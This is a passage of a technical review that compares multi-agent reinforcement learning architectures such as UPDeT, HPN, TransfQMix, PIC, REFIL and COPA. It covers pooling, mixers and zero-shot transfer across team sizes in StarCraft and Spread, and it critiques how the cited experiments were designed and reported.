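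Park and colleagues compared SPECTra's attention, which uses the agent's own row as the only query, with full self-attention followed by a mean over all the output rows. They tested both on SMACv2's five-against-five battles, for each of the game's three races, with VDN's sum as the mixer. The single query performed better and needed less computation. They conclude that self-attention makes the task needlessly hard to learn.

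That conclusion is too strong, because both networks had one attention layer, where extra queries don't change the output for the agent's own row. The experiment therefore compares reading out the agent's own row with averaging all the rows. With ten units in view, the agent's own row makes up a tenth of that average, whereas SPECTra adds the agent's embedding to the attention output without scaling it down. As in the StarCraft test with 3 to 8 units, averaging may have done worse because it diluted the agent's information about itself.

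### Reading attack values from one vector

UPDeT reads the value of attacking an enemy from that enemy's own output row. Hu, Zhu and colleagues tried several alternatives in SMAC:

| Change to UPDeT | Result |
|---|---|
| Each output row gives one action value or none | never beat the enemy |
| All output rows aggregated into one vector, which gives every action value | worse than a recurrent network |
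| Attack values read from the wrong enemies' rows | worse than a recurrent network |
| No memory from one step to the next | much worse than UPDeT |
| A separate memory for every entity | slower to learn, about the same in the end |

The recurrent network is the standard agent network with a GRU. Hao and colleagues' proof about swapped enemies suggests a simpler explanation for the second row of the table than a problem with pooling itself. If the aggregated vector ignores the order of the entities, the network can learn that this is a good moment to attack, but not which attack action hits the wounded marine. Reading attack values from the wrong rows creates much the same problem. The network then computes the value of attacking a wounded enemy from a healthy enemy's row, and without numbered tags it can't reliably look up the intended target from that row.

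Hao and colleagues tested the effects of pooling and the output layer separately in an experiment with HPN. They first gave QMIX an agent network that embeds every entity with one shared matrix, sums the results, and passes the sum to an ordinary output layer. Over four SMAC maps, with five runs each, this network ranked below plain QMIX. On two of those maps, they then replaced its output layer with HPN's, which computes each attack value from the target's own features. The modified network ranked above QMIX but below the full HPN, which differs only in generating a separate embedding matrix for each entity.

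A plain sum therefore summarized these battles well enough to beat QMIX, once the outputs distinguished between enemies. Hao and colleagues also enlarged QMIX's agent network until it had more parameters than HPN's. QMIX then performed worse, so the size of HPN's network doesn't explain its advantage.

### Changing the agent network or the mixer alone

TransfQMix has a transformer in both the agent network and the mixer. Gallici and colleagues trained all four combinations of old and new parts:

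| Agent network | Mixer | Spread, average over 3 to 6 agents | 5m_vs_6m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | QMIX | baseline | baseline |
| Recurrent | Transformer | better | no better |
| Transformer | QMIX | clearly better | no better |
| Transformer | Transformer | best | best |

In Spread, the transformer agents and the transformer mixer each helped on their own, although the agents were less stable with QMIX's mixer than with the transformer mixer. Gallici and colleagues also gave plain QMIX the entity version of the state, flattened into one vector. This made little difference, so the gains in Spread don't come from the rearranged state alone.

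On 5m_vs_6m, neither transformer helped without the other. Gallici and colleagues conclude that both networks have to use the entity structure, but the training settings may also explain the result. They tuned TransfQMix on this map. Its transformers used the Adam optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) with a learning rate of 0.001, while the recurrent methods used RMSProp with a rate of 0.0005. TransfQMix's training targets also covered several future steps, while the recurrent methods' targets covered only one. The settings that suited TransfQMix didn't work well for the recurrent methods, and Gallici and colleagues don't specify which settings the two mixed networks used. A network that is half recurrent and half transformer could do badly under either. But both mixed networks improved in Spread, where nobody had tuned anything, so the settings can't have been a serious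 handicap everywhere.

Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison in SMACv2's battles of 10 against 11, again for all three races. SPECTra's agent network with QMIX's mixer did better than HPN's agent network with the same mixer, and replacing QMIX's mixer with SPECTra's improved the result further. (Their text describes the middle network the other way round, as HPN with SPECTra's mixer, but their table of settings and their conclusions fit only this reading.)

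Park and colleagues did not report the fourth combination, HPN's agent network with SPECTra's mixer. The comparison therefore can't show whether the new mixer helps without the new agent network, and the results on Spread and 5m_vs_6m differ on whether the mixer helps. The comparison is also a poor test of pooling. Park and colleagues take the advantage of SPECTra's agent network as evidence that attention beats mean pooling, but HPN sums rather than averages, and the two agent networks also embed entities and compute attack values differently.

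How much the mixer matters can depend on the training objective too. Iqbal and colleagues' full method, REFIL, combines attention QMIX with a training objective that uses two random groups of entities and two values per agent. When VDN's sum replaced the mixer, REFIL did much worse, falling below even VDN with attention and no random groups. Iqbal and colleagues' explanation is that a group's prospects depend on what is happening around it. The mixing network receives the whole state, so it can give more weight to whichever of an agent's two values is more informative at that moment, while a sum has to count both equally.

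The papers on UPDeT, TransfQMix and SPECTra don't state how many training runs these comparisons are based on, so small differences may be due to chance. Park and colleagues also smoothed their curves by giving the running average 99% of the weight at each point, which hides much of the variation.

### A pooled critic for up to 200 agents

The experiments with the largest teams use a different kind of learning, called actor-critic. Each agent has a policy network that outputs actions directly, and a separate critic estimates how much reward will follow. A central critic takes every agent's observation and action as input. Like a mixing network, it is used only during training, but it doesn't have to be monotonic, because agents don't choose actions by maximising their own values.

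Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019), in *PIC*, took an actor-critic method called MADDPG and replaced its ordinary critic with one that ignores the order of the agents. Their permutation-invariant critic treats the agents as nodes of a graph in which every agent is linked to every other. Each of its two layers updates agent $i$'s vector $h_i$ as follows:

$$h_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j \ne i} h_j W_{other} + h_i W_{self} \Big)$$

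Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The critic then takes the maximum of each coordinate over the agents and turns the result into a single value. Its number of parameters hardly depends on the number of agents. It has about 40,000 parameters for eight agents and 46,000 for 100, while the ordinary critic grows from 44,000 to 413,000.

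One test game is cooperative navigation, a landmark-covering task like Spread. The table gives the average reward over five runs at the end of training. Rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Ordinary critic | PIC | Reduction in penalty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −356 | 2% | 0.19 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −3,383 | 14% | < 0.001 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −1,999 | 69% | < 0.001 |
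| 30 | −20,722 | −11,363 | 45% | 0.02 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −71,495 | 44% | 0.003 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −436,215 | 13% | 0.048 |

With three agents, the difference could easily be chance. It is large from 15 to 100 agents and shrinks at 200, where the evidence is also weaker. Shuffling the agents' order during training, so that the ordinary critic could learn to ignore it, helped little or not at all. Building order-independence into the network worked much better. Most results in the other three games point the same way. One exception is a game with eight agents of two kinds, where the two critics' scores are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

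Liu and colleagues describe average pooling as an equally suitable last step, but report no comparison with the maximum. They did vary which agents each node averages over:

| Game | 2 nearest agents | 6 nearest agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 15 agents | −2,162 | −2,059 | −1,977 |
| Chasing prey, 15 agents | 3,014 | 3,163 | 10,239 |
| Pushing a ball, 15 agents | −2,370 | −2,270 | −2,225 |
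| Navigation, 16 agents of two kinds | −2,635 | −2,552 | −1,820 |

Including everyone was best in all four games and more than tripled the reward in the chase. The agents themselves don't necessarily need to observe everyone, though. In navigation with six or more agents, each policy network received only the five nearest agents and landmarks. Its input was therefore the same length with 6 agents as with 200, so it could have run at any size in between, but Liu and colleagues trained a new network for every size.

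The maximum is a surprising choice for a critic, because rewards in navigation grow with team size and the maximum carries almost no information about it. It does no harm here because the critic only ever handles 30 agents, so its weights can encode the reward scale for 30. That scale would be wrong if the same critic were used for 60 agents.

HPN's input layer also makes a better critic for small teams than maximum pooling over graph layers, the method PIC uses. When Hao and colleagues built it into MADDPG's critic, it beat PIC by a wide margin in navigation with six agents and in a chase with three.

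### Four tests of UPDeT

Results for whole networks can differ even when the architecture is the same. UPDeT is the clearest example, because four groups have tested it and reached different conclusions.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues report that UPDeT brought large gains over recurrent networks on hard maps. On 5m_vs_6m, it improved results with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, a third way of combining agents' values. On 4m_vs_5m, they report an improvement of around 80% with VDN. UPDeT kept a clear advantage on 10m_vs_11m and 20m_vs_21m. Gallici and colleagues found no advantage for UPDeT over recurrent networks on the maps with marines, and it failed on 27m_vs_30m. Hao and colleagues ranked UPDeT above QMIX. Park and colleagues saw its performance drop sharply at 20 against 20.

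| Tested by | Battles | Mixer | Compared with | Result for UPDeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zhu and colleagues | SMAC, up to 20 against 21 | VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | recurrent networks | large gains on hard maps |
| Gallici and colleagues | SMAC, up to 27 against 30 | QMIX | recurrent networks | no gain, failure on the largest map |
| Hao and colleagues | SMAC, up to 8 against 9 | QMIX | tuned recurrent QMIX | better |
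| Park and colleagues | SMACv2, up to 20 against 20 | VDN, QMIX | SPECTra and HPN | sharp drop at 20 against 20 with QMIX |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. Park and colleagues did not include a plain recurrent network in their comparison, so UPDeT could have dropped sharply at 20 against 20 and still have been better than one. The direct contradiction is on 5m_vs_6m, where Hu, Zhu and colleagues found a large gain with QMIX's mixer and Gallici and colleagues found none with the same mixer.

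Hu, Zhu and colleagues may have compared UPDeT with poorly tuned recurrent networks, which could have inflated their gains but probably doesn't explain them entirely. Hao and colleagues used a version of QMIX whose training settings other researchers had already optimised, and UPDeT still performed better over four maps, including 5m_vs_6m.

The settings in Gallici and colleagues' test are a more likely cause. They trained UPDeT with the optimiser, learning rate and training targets they had chosen for TransfQMix. They had seen that these settings didn't suit the recurrent methods, so there is little reason to assume they suited UPDeT. They also stopped after 2 million steps, whereas Hao and colleagues trained for 10 million. If UPDeT learns slowly at first, the shorter test would miss its advantage. Gallici and colleagues' own transformer agents with QMIX's mixer, a design close to UPDeT,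 also failed to improve on QMIX on this map. But that result comes from the same code, and perhaps the same settings, so it is only weak support for their UPDeT result.

The failures in large battles need a separate explanation. Park and colleagues attribute them to self-attention's inability to handle the growing number of relations between entities. But TransfQMix also runs self-attention over every unit, with the same width and number of layers as UPDeT, and it did well on 27m_vs_30m.

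Neither self-attention nor QMIX's ordinary mixer is enough to cause UPDeT's failure by itself. The mixer does grow quickly with the team. In Park and colleagues' Protoss battles, it accounts for about 38,000 of UPDeT's 81,000 parameters at five against five, and for 201,000 of its 245,000 at twenty against twenty. But HPN had a mixer of exactly the same size in those battles, and Park and colleagues describe a sharp drop only for UPDeT. The combination of self-attention and the mixer might be enough to cause the failure, and so might the way the experimenters trained UPDeT.

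Batch size, the number of recorded episodes used for each weight update, is one possible explanation for UPDeT's collapse at 20 against 20. To save memory, Park and colleagues reduced it from 128 episodes at five a side to 32 at ten and 10 at twenty. Smaller batches make updates noisier. All the methods were trained with these batch sizes, but the noise may have hurt UPDeT's two-layer transformer more than SPECTra's single layer or HPN's sum. Hu, Zhu and colleagues also reduced the batch size for their largest battle, though only from 32 to 24, and saw no collapse. Running UPDeT at 20 against 20 with only the batch size changed would test this explanation. Batch size can't explain the failure on 27m_vs_30m, because Gallici and colleagues kept it at 32 on every map.

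### Why a fixed team size can't rank pooling rules for transfer

In nearly all of these comparisons, the experimenters trained a new network for each task and tested it on that same task. Iqbal and colleagues mixed team sizes, but they tested on the same range of 3 to 8 units that they trained on. The results therefore rank pooling rules by how quickly a network learns and how well it plays after training at familiar team sizes, and that ranking may not hold at new sizes.

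Scores at a single team size can't show whether summing or averaging entity embeddings works better at other sizes. Spread with three agents and three landmarks always has six entities, so the sum of their embeddings is six times the mean. Any network that uses the sum therefore has an equivalent that uses the mean and has weights six times as large in the next layer. At this size, the two produce the same action in every situation and so get the same score, though one might learn faster because the scale of a layer's input affects training.

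If the new entities resemble the old ones, moving to six agents and six landmarks roughly doubles the sum but leaves the mean about the same, so the two networks may steer the same agent towards different landmarks. To find out which pooling rule carries over better, an experimenter could train two networks that differ only in their pooling rule with three and four agents, then score both with six and compare them with a network trained with six from the start.

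## Training at one team size and testing at another without further training

Several groups have trained networks at a single team size and tested them zero-shot at others. The results range from no loss in performance to total failure. This variation comes partly from the networks and partly from other things that change with team size.

### Spread with three to six agents

Gallici and colleagues trained a separate TransfQMix network for each team size of 3, 4, 5 and 6 agents on Spread, a game in which agents try to cover landmarks. Each agent's attention covers the agents and landmarks it observes, plus its memory row. They tested each network at all four sizes, with 1,000 episodes per combination. The score is the share of landmarks with an agent within a distance of 0.3 at the end of an episode.

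| Trained with | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 agents | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 5 agents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 6 agents | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Best other method, trained at the tested size | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the 3-agent network's score falls by 0.23 from three agents to six. This drop overstates how badly the network transfers, because Spread is harder with six agents, and even the network trained with six scores only 0.84 there. The 3-agent network scores 0.09 below that network on the same six-agent task. The other 0.14 of the drop is the difference between the two networks' scores when each plays at its own training size.

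A reader who compares scores only within a row can also miss poor transfer. When tested with three agents, the 6-agent network scores 0.91, which is 0.07 below the 0.98 of the network trained with three, even though it is an improvement on the 0.84 it scores with six.

The 4-agent network does better with five agents than the network trained with five (0.90 against 0.82), and slightly better with six than the network trained with six (0.86 against 0.84). Gallici and colleagues suggest that four agents are enough to require strong coordination but not so many that training becomes unstable. The differences could also be due to chance. They don't state how many training runs each row is based on, and averaging over 1,000 test episodes reduces the effect of random landmark positions but not of random variation in training. The 5-agent network scores below the 6-agent network at every size, including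 five, which may mean that its training went badly. The difference of 0.02 with six agents is therefore no evidence that the 4-agent network is really better at that size.

All the transferred networks beat the best of the other methods, even though those methods had trained at the tested size. This advantage comes more from TransfQMix's design than from transfer, since the network trained with 6 agents also leads by 0.51 when tested with 6 agents.

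### UPDeT with three, five and seven marines

UPDeT's attention also runs over the observed units and a memory row. Hu, Zhu and colleagues use moves between seven, five and three marines a side as their example of zero-shot transfer. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), which introduces a transfer method called MATTAR, gives UPDeT's win rates for a wider range of moves. UPDeT was trained separately on four StarCraft maps (5 marines against 5, 5 against 6, 8 against 9, and 10 against 11), with five runs each, then tested on other maps without tuning. The paper reports the best and the mean of the four win rates.

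| Battle | Best of the four networks | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 4 against 4 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 7 against 7 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 against 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 7 against 8 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The table doesn't list each network separately, but the results still limit what the win rates of the network trained at five against five could have been. At seven against seven, the four win rates average 0.97, so the lowest is at least about 0.86 and this network carried over well. At three against three, the best network won only 42% of its battles, so this one won at most 42%.

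Three against three is not a hard battle. MATTAR, which had trained on all four maps together, won it 94% of the time without having its policy retrained, so UPDeT's low score is mainly a failure of transfer. This is surprising, because a five-against-five battle often shrinks to three against three as marines die. But by then the survivors are wounded and already in range, so training at five may not prepare a network for the start of a three-against-three battle, when the marines are healthy and still have to approach each other.

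UPDeT also did worse with smaller teams when the army was mixed. On a map with seven marines, two Marauders and a Medivac on each side, three UPDeT networks won 96% of battles on average. With two fewer marines on each side, the best of them won 43%. Transfer to a smaller team is therefore not always easier than transfer to a larger one.

In the battle of five against six, one of the four networks won 93% of the time, presumably the one trained on that map. The mean across all four was 24%, so the other three must have averaged about 1%, although two of them had learned to fight outnumbered in larger battles.

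### When the right behaviour depends on the number

Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, trained a policy with five agents and tested it on teams of two to eight. Their agents use attention first to summarise the landmarks and then over messages from teammates. In the coverage task, each agent must reach its own landmark, much as in Spread. In the formation task, the agents must form a regular polygon around a landmark, and in the line task they must space themselves evenly between two landmarks. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes when messages can reach every teammate. The last column is for a policy trained and tested with six agents.

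| Task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Trained with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 | 93 |
| Formation | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| Line | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 | 100 |

Coverage transfers best because one rule, "go to a landmark that nobody else is taking", works for any number of agents. In the formation task, neighbours on the polygon have to stand 120 degrees apart around the landmark with three agents, 72 degrees with five and 45 degrees with eight. "Spread out evenly" and "stand 72 degrees apart" give the same formation with five agents, so training at that size gives the network no reason to prefer the first rule, just as the small teams at the bridge had no reason to learn its limit.

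A small part of the decline in coverage comes from the score, which counts an episode as a success only if every agent succeeds, so larger teams have more chances to fail. If a team of five succeeds in 98% of episodes and its agents fail independently, a team of eight equally reliable agents would succeed in 97%, not 41%.

Comparing a transferred policy with one trained at the target size can also mislead. When messages had a limited range, the five-agent policy succeeded in 99% of coverage episodes with six agents, while the policy trained with six succeeded in 5%. Training with six had failed, so the 94-point lead is weak evidence of how close the transferred policy came to the best possible play. Agarwal and colleagues don't state whether the five-agent policy had started from a three-agent one, as in their curriculum experiments.

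### Copying one agent's policy

A network can accept new team sizes without attention over entities. In *Post-Training Policy Replication ... across Team Sizes*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) trained agents to collect objects on a grid of 49 by 25 cells. A manager can assign each agent to one half of the grid or to all of it. The network applies attention to patches of the map and of the agent's own 7-by-7 view, and the number of patches is the same for every team. The input has the same dimensions for any team size because all the other agents' positions go into one layer of the view, and all their assigned regions are added together in one map.

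Takahagi and colleagues trained a team of four agents, each with its own policy, then copied one of these policies to every agent in teams of three, four and five. They compared these teams with teams of the same size whose agents had trained individually. They averaged the results for the copied policies over the four possible source policies.

| Team size | Reward, trained at this size | Reward, copied | Difference | Objects, trained at this size | Objects, copied |
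|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% | 117.8 | 117.6 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% | 143.8 | 134.1 |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% | 150.0 | 145.8 |

With four agents, the team size is the same as in training, so the 7.1% loss comes from giving every agent the same policy. The 3.6% loss with five agents therefore doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The comparison teams also trained for different lengths of time, with 10,000 episodes for three agents, 30,000 for four and 50,000 for five, while the copied policy always had 30,000. Takahagi and colleagues think the copied policy led with three agents because it learned to coordinate better over its longer training, for example by avoiding collisions.

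A loss of 3.6% is also larger than it sounds, because a fifth agent adds little in this game. Five copies earned more than four copies (140.3 against 131.5), but slightly less than four individually trained agents (141.5). For teams of six and eight, Takahagi and colleagues show where the agents collected objects but don't compare their scores with those of teams trained at those sizes.

The performance lost through copying matters for other studies as well. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that generates policies with hypernetworks and reports stable performance as the number of agents changes. The experimenters ran two rival methods at new team sizes by copying the policies those methods had learned, and the rivals' performance stagnated or got worse. If a rival's agents had learned different roles, the copying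 may explain part of its poor performance.

### Adapting a policy trained alone

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, freeze a policy that has only trained alone and place a small trainable network, the adapter, in front of it. The adapter combines the agent's own observation with local information about its neighbours into an altered observation in the format the frozen policy accepts. The adapter uses no attention, and its input has a fixed length because the input summarises the agent's surroundings instead of listing its teammates.

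Abboud and Gal trained adapters with 64 agents in POGEMA, a grid pathfinding game, and with 8 agents in two games with simulated robots. At other team sizes, the adapted policies often matched or beat policies trained in full with 64 or 8 agents. They also beat the frozen policy without an adapter, usually by a wider margin as teams grew beyond the training size.

All the policies in this comparison were trained at the same team size and tested at another, so the comparison ranks them against each other but not against policies trained at the target size. The scores also depend on the number of agents. POGEMA's score is the number of goals reached per time step, which tends to rise with more agents. In the Navigation game, the score is the number of steps until all agents are at their goals at once, and a larger team has to wait for more agents.

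The frozen policy without an adapter is a useful control because it ignores its teammates. If it did nearly as well as the adapted policy at a new team size, the test would require little coordination, and the adapted policy's success would be weak evidence that coordination transfers.

### What else changes with the number of agents

Adding agents to a field of fixed size can hurt performance because they get in each other's way, or help because they cover more landmarks by accident. Agarwal and colleagues used a field of 2 by 2 units, which gave each agent 0.8 square units in a team of five but only 0.5 in a team of eight. On a field of this size, agents that stopped at random points would occupy about 17% of the landmarks when there are three and about 32% when there are six, by Gallici and colleagues' measure. If Gallici and colleagues' version of Spread used the same field, the best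 other method's score of 0.33 with six agents is close to what random positions would give.

Enlarging the field as agents are added keeps the density constant but increases the distances. Going from three agents to six would require a field about 2.8 units wide, and some landmarks would be farther away than any in training. Testing on both the original and the enlarged field would show whether the network has more trouble with crowding or with distance.

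The balance of forces can matter more than the number of entities. In the UPDeT tests, adding one enemy reduced the best win rate from 97% at four against four to zero at four against five. A change in team sizes can also shift the balance in the network's favour. *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that a policy trained with 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings won half its battles with 18 Zealots against 36. The team had tripled, but each Zealot now faced two enemies instead of four. Judging whether 50% is good would require a comparison with a network trained at 18 against 36.

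Comparing raw rewards across team sizes can make a policy that transferred perfectly look worse, because the scale of the reward changes with the number of agents. The original version of Spread multiplies the reward by $2n$. If every landmark is 0.3 units from its nearest agent and no agents collide, the reward per step is −5.4 with three agents and −21.6 with six, although the landmarks are equally well covered. PettingZoo, a later collection of such games, removed the multiplier, but the reward still doubles from −0.9 to −1.8.

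Input features can change even when the number of entities doesn't. SMAC's unit-type codes vary in length from map to map, and codes of the same length may refer to different units. A network moved between maps with same-length codes would run, but it might treat a marine as a Zealot and score poorly for reasons unrelated to team size. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by moving networks between maps with the same unit types. UPDeT's published code, for instance, supports only battles between marines. Good results on those maps are evidence that a network can handle a different number of familiar units, but they don't test it on new unit types.

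### What a zero-shot test should report

The comparison network at the target size should train until its score levels off. The score should have the same range at every size, and it helps to report what random agents or agents that ignore their teammates would get. The tests described here meet these standards only in part:

| Test | What attention runs over | Network trained at the target size | Score | Training runs |
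|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransfQMix in Spread | observed entities and memory | at every size | share of landmarks | not stated |
| UPDeT with marines | observed units and memory | only on the four training maps | win rate | 5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | landmarks, then teammates' messages | at 3 and 6 agents | share of episodes in which the whole team succeeds | not stated |
| Takahagi and colleagues | patches of the map and view | at 3, 4 and 5 agents, with unequal training | team totals | not stated |
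| MATES | nothing | none | depends on team size | not stated |

Comparing transferred networks on the same target task also controls for difficulty, but the result can still depend on how well each network played the original task. *Decompose a Task into Generalizable Subtasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight transfers from one StarCraft map to a harder one, for example from 8 marines a side to 25. Its method, DT2GS, learns a small set of subtasks and uses attention to relate the current subtask to the observed entities. Averaged over the eight transfers and four training runs, DT2GS's win rate was about 22 percentage points higher than UPDeT's. That lead could come from better transfer or from already playing better on the original maps. Reporting each method's score before and after transfer would help to separate these explanations.

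Several training runs, each tested at the new team size, are needed to show how often the learned rule carries over, because networks that play equally well at the training size can behave differently at other sizes. In the formation task, the agents in one run might learn to spread out evenly and those in another to stand 72 degrees apart. Both would score 100% with five agents, but only the first would succeed with eight. Abboud and Gal's confidence intervals, which cover 30 test episodes, would not show this difference.

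## Training on a range of team sizes and testing on others

In the formation task, "spread out evenly" and "stand 72 degrees apart" produce the same arrangement with five agents, so training only at that size does not favor either rule. Training on several team sizes favors the first, because the second fails with three or six agents. A rule that works at every trained size can still fail with larger teams, so testing at held-out sizes remains necessary.

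### Random groups of entities

Iqbal and colleagues built REFIL on attention QMIX. It trains on mixed team sizes and adds a second loss designed to teach agents when they can ignore part of what they see. An agent that ignores a fight on the far side of the map can value its own fight the same way whether the battle has six units or sixteen.

For each episode, the algorithm draws a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It puts each entity in the first group with probability $p$ and in the second otherwise. Suppose marines 1, 2 and 3 face enemies A, B and C, and the first group is 1, 2 and A. The agent network then runs twice more for every marine, with a different attention mask each time. For marine 1, one run covers only 1, 2 and A and gives a value $Q_I^1$ for the marine's action. The other covers only 3, B and C and gives $Q_O^1$. For marine 3, the two sets swap roles. The visibility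 mask still applies, so an enemy behind a hill stays hidden in both runs.

Three marines produce six values this way, and $n$ agents produce $2n$. The mixer combines them into one team value, $Q_{aux}$. Training compares $Q_{aux}$ with the same target as the ordinary team value and weights the two losses by $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_Q + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is plain attention QMIX. Iqbal and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ in their main StarCraft runs. The random groups are used only in training, and agents act on everything they can see.

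Drawing a new $p$ each time makes lopsided splits common. With 11 entities, the first group is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 11, so in half of all episodes one group has at most two members. If the algorithm flipped a fair coin for each entity instead, that would happen in 7% of episodes. The network therefore trains often on very small sets of entities, even when the battles are large. It never trains on sets larger than the full battle, so the extra loss should help more with transfer to smaller teams than to larger ones.

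### REFIL's results at familiar sizes

Iqbal and colleagues first tested the idea in a game where they knew which entities mattered. Eight agents, each belonging to one of two groups, start in random cells of a ring of six. An agent can move clockwise, move counter-clockwise or stay. The team receives a reward of 2.5 whenever all members of a group are in one cell, a penalty of 2.5 if a completed group breaks up, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent can play perfectly while ignoring the other group.

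The REFIL paper compares REFIL, which splits the entities at random, with attention QMIX and with a variant that splits them by their true groups. In the 2020 version of the paper, with 12 runs per method, using the true groups alone brought no significant gain over attention QMIX, while random groups did better than both. The paper's explanation is that random splits sometimes isolate a situation that recurs under many group assignments, such as two members of the same group in neighbouring cells. Another variant, which drew random subsets from within the true groups, did best in the 2020 version, but that advantage does not appear in the final paper.

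In StarCraft, REFIL won more battles than attention QMIX and every other baseline on each of the three sets of battles with varying armies, over six runs. Performance rose as $\lambda$ increased from 0, peaked, and then collapsed. At $\lambda = 1$ the network learned nothing useful. With this setting, no loss directly trains the values based on the full view, which the agents use to choose actions and the algorithm uses to compute training targets.

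Random grouping doesn't require attention. Iqbal and colleagues also built a version for ordinary fixed-size networks, which replaces the features of excluded entities with zeros instead of masking them. On the standard SMAC maps, where the armies are the same in every episode, this version improved on QMIX in two of three cases.

None of these results involves a new team size. Iqbal and colleagues present the final version, published at ICML in 2021, as a way to learn more efficiently across several tasks. *Code for Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, de Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes the accompanying repository, which lists the three sets of battles as training tasks and has no held-out set. A test with more than eight enemies would also have required a larger output layer, because attention QMIX has a fixed maximum number of attack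 actions.

### A coach that sees the whole map

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, tested REFIL and attention QMIX on larger teams. They concluded that REFIL does not always improve on attention QMIX, although it doubles the computation. In Iqbal and colleagues' own timings, REFIL took less than twice as long, with 10 million StarCraft steps taking about 24 hours, compared with 16 for attention QMIX. The two estimates are compatible because the extra runs of the network don't slow down the simulator.

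The COPA method starts from a problem that no architecture can solve if agents see too little. Suppose only one agent should do a job. The team earns that agent's skill level but loses 1 for each extra agent that does the job. An agent with skill 2 should act if its only teammate has skill 1, and hold back if the teammate has skill 3. In a team that never changes, agents can learn whether to act by trial and error. But if teammates come and go, an agent that can't see them can't tell whether it should act.

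COPA therefore adds a coach, a network that observes every entity and summarises them with its own attention layer. Every four time steps, the coach sends each agent a vector called a strategy, and the agent computes its action values from its own history and the latest strategy. An additional loss favours strategies that a separate network can identify from what the agent observes and does afterwards, which discourages agents from ignoring the strategies. The agents still need the coach after training, so they no longer act on their own observations alone.

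To save messages, the coach can send a new strategy only when it differs from the old one by at least a threshold $\beta$. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in value is at most

$$\frac{2(n\eta\beta + \kappa)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ limits the error of the learned values, $\eta$ limits their sensitivity to one agent's strategy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound grows with the number of agents $n$, so the same threshold carries a weaker guarantee for a larger team.

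The main test is a game in which agents collect resources of three colours, carry them home and catch an occasional invader. Agents differ in speed and in how well they collect each colour. Training used teams of two to four. The tests used five agents, six agents, and a team that gained or lost a member every 8 to 12 steps while staying between two and six. The scores are average rewards over 1,000 scenarios and five training runs:

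| Method | What the agents know | 5 agents | 6 agents | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written greedy rule | – | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |
| REFIL | local view | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 |
| Attention QMIX | local view | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 |
| Attention QMIX | full view every 4 steps | 93.1 | 104.2 | 68.9 |
| Attention QMIX | full view | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 |
| COPA | local view and coach | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 |
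| COPA, about half as many messages | local view and coach | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 |

REFIL did slightly worse than attention QMIX in all three tests. This may be weak evidence about random groups in general, because the agents had almost nothing to ignore. Each agent could see only 0.2 units around it on a map 1.8 units wide, or about 4% of the map's area. If the other entities were spread evenly, an agent would see an average of about 0.5 of them. In their StarCraft battles, Liu and colleagues found that the random groups helped, and they added them to COPA there.

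The largest differences in the table come from how much of the map the agents could see. With five agents, attention QMIX scored about 60% higher with a view of the whole map than with a local view. Both versions used the same kind of attention and had to handle an unfamiliar number of agents, so the low score with a local view is mostly due to what the agents couldn't see.

Nobody trained a network with five or six agents for comparison, but the greedy rule is a useful baseline because it needs no training. COPA beat the greedy rule by 52% with five agents and by 43% with six. Attention QMIX with a local view reached 84% of the greedy rule's score with five agents and 81% with six. Both methods therefore did slightly worse relative to the greedy rule as the team size moved further from those used in training. The new size may not be the only cause, since the tests also drew skills from a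 continuous range, while training used only three levels.

A wider view can lower scores in tests that include new team sizes. In a second game, robots put out fires on a 10 by 10 grid of buildings. They trained in teams of three to five with up to six fires and were tested in teams of two to eight with up to eight fires. Attention QMIX and REFIL did worse with a full view than with a local one. COPA beat both, but its score also fell as Liu and colleagues widened the robots' own view. They suggest that a full view makes learning harder. The published averages combine all seven tested team sizes, including the three used in training, so they don't isolate the effect of new sizes.

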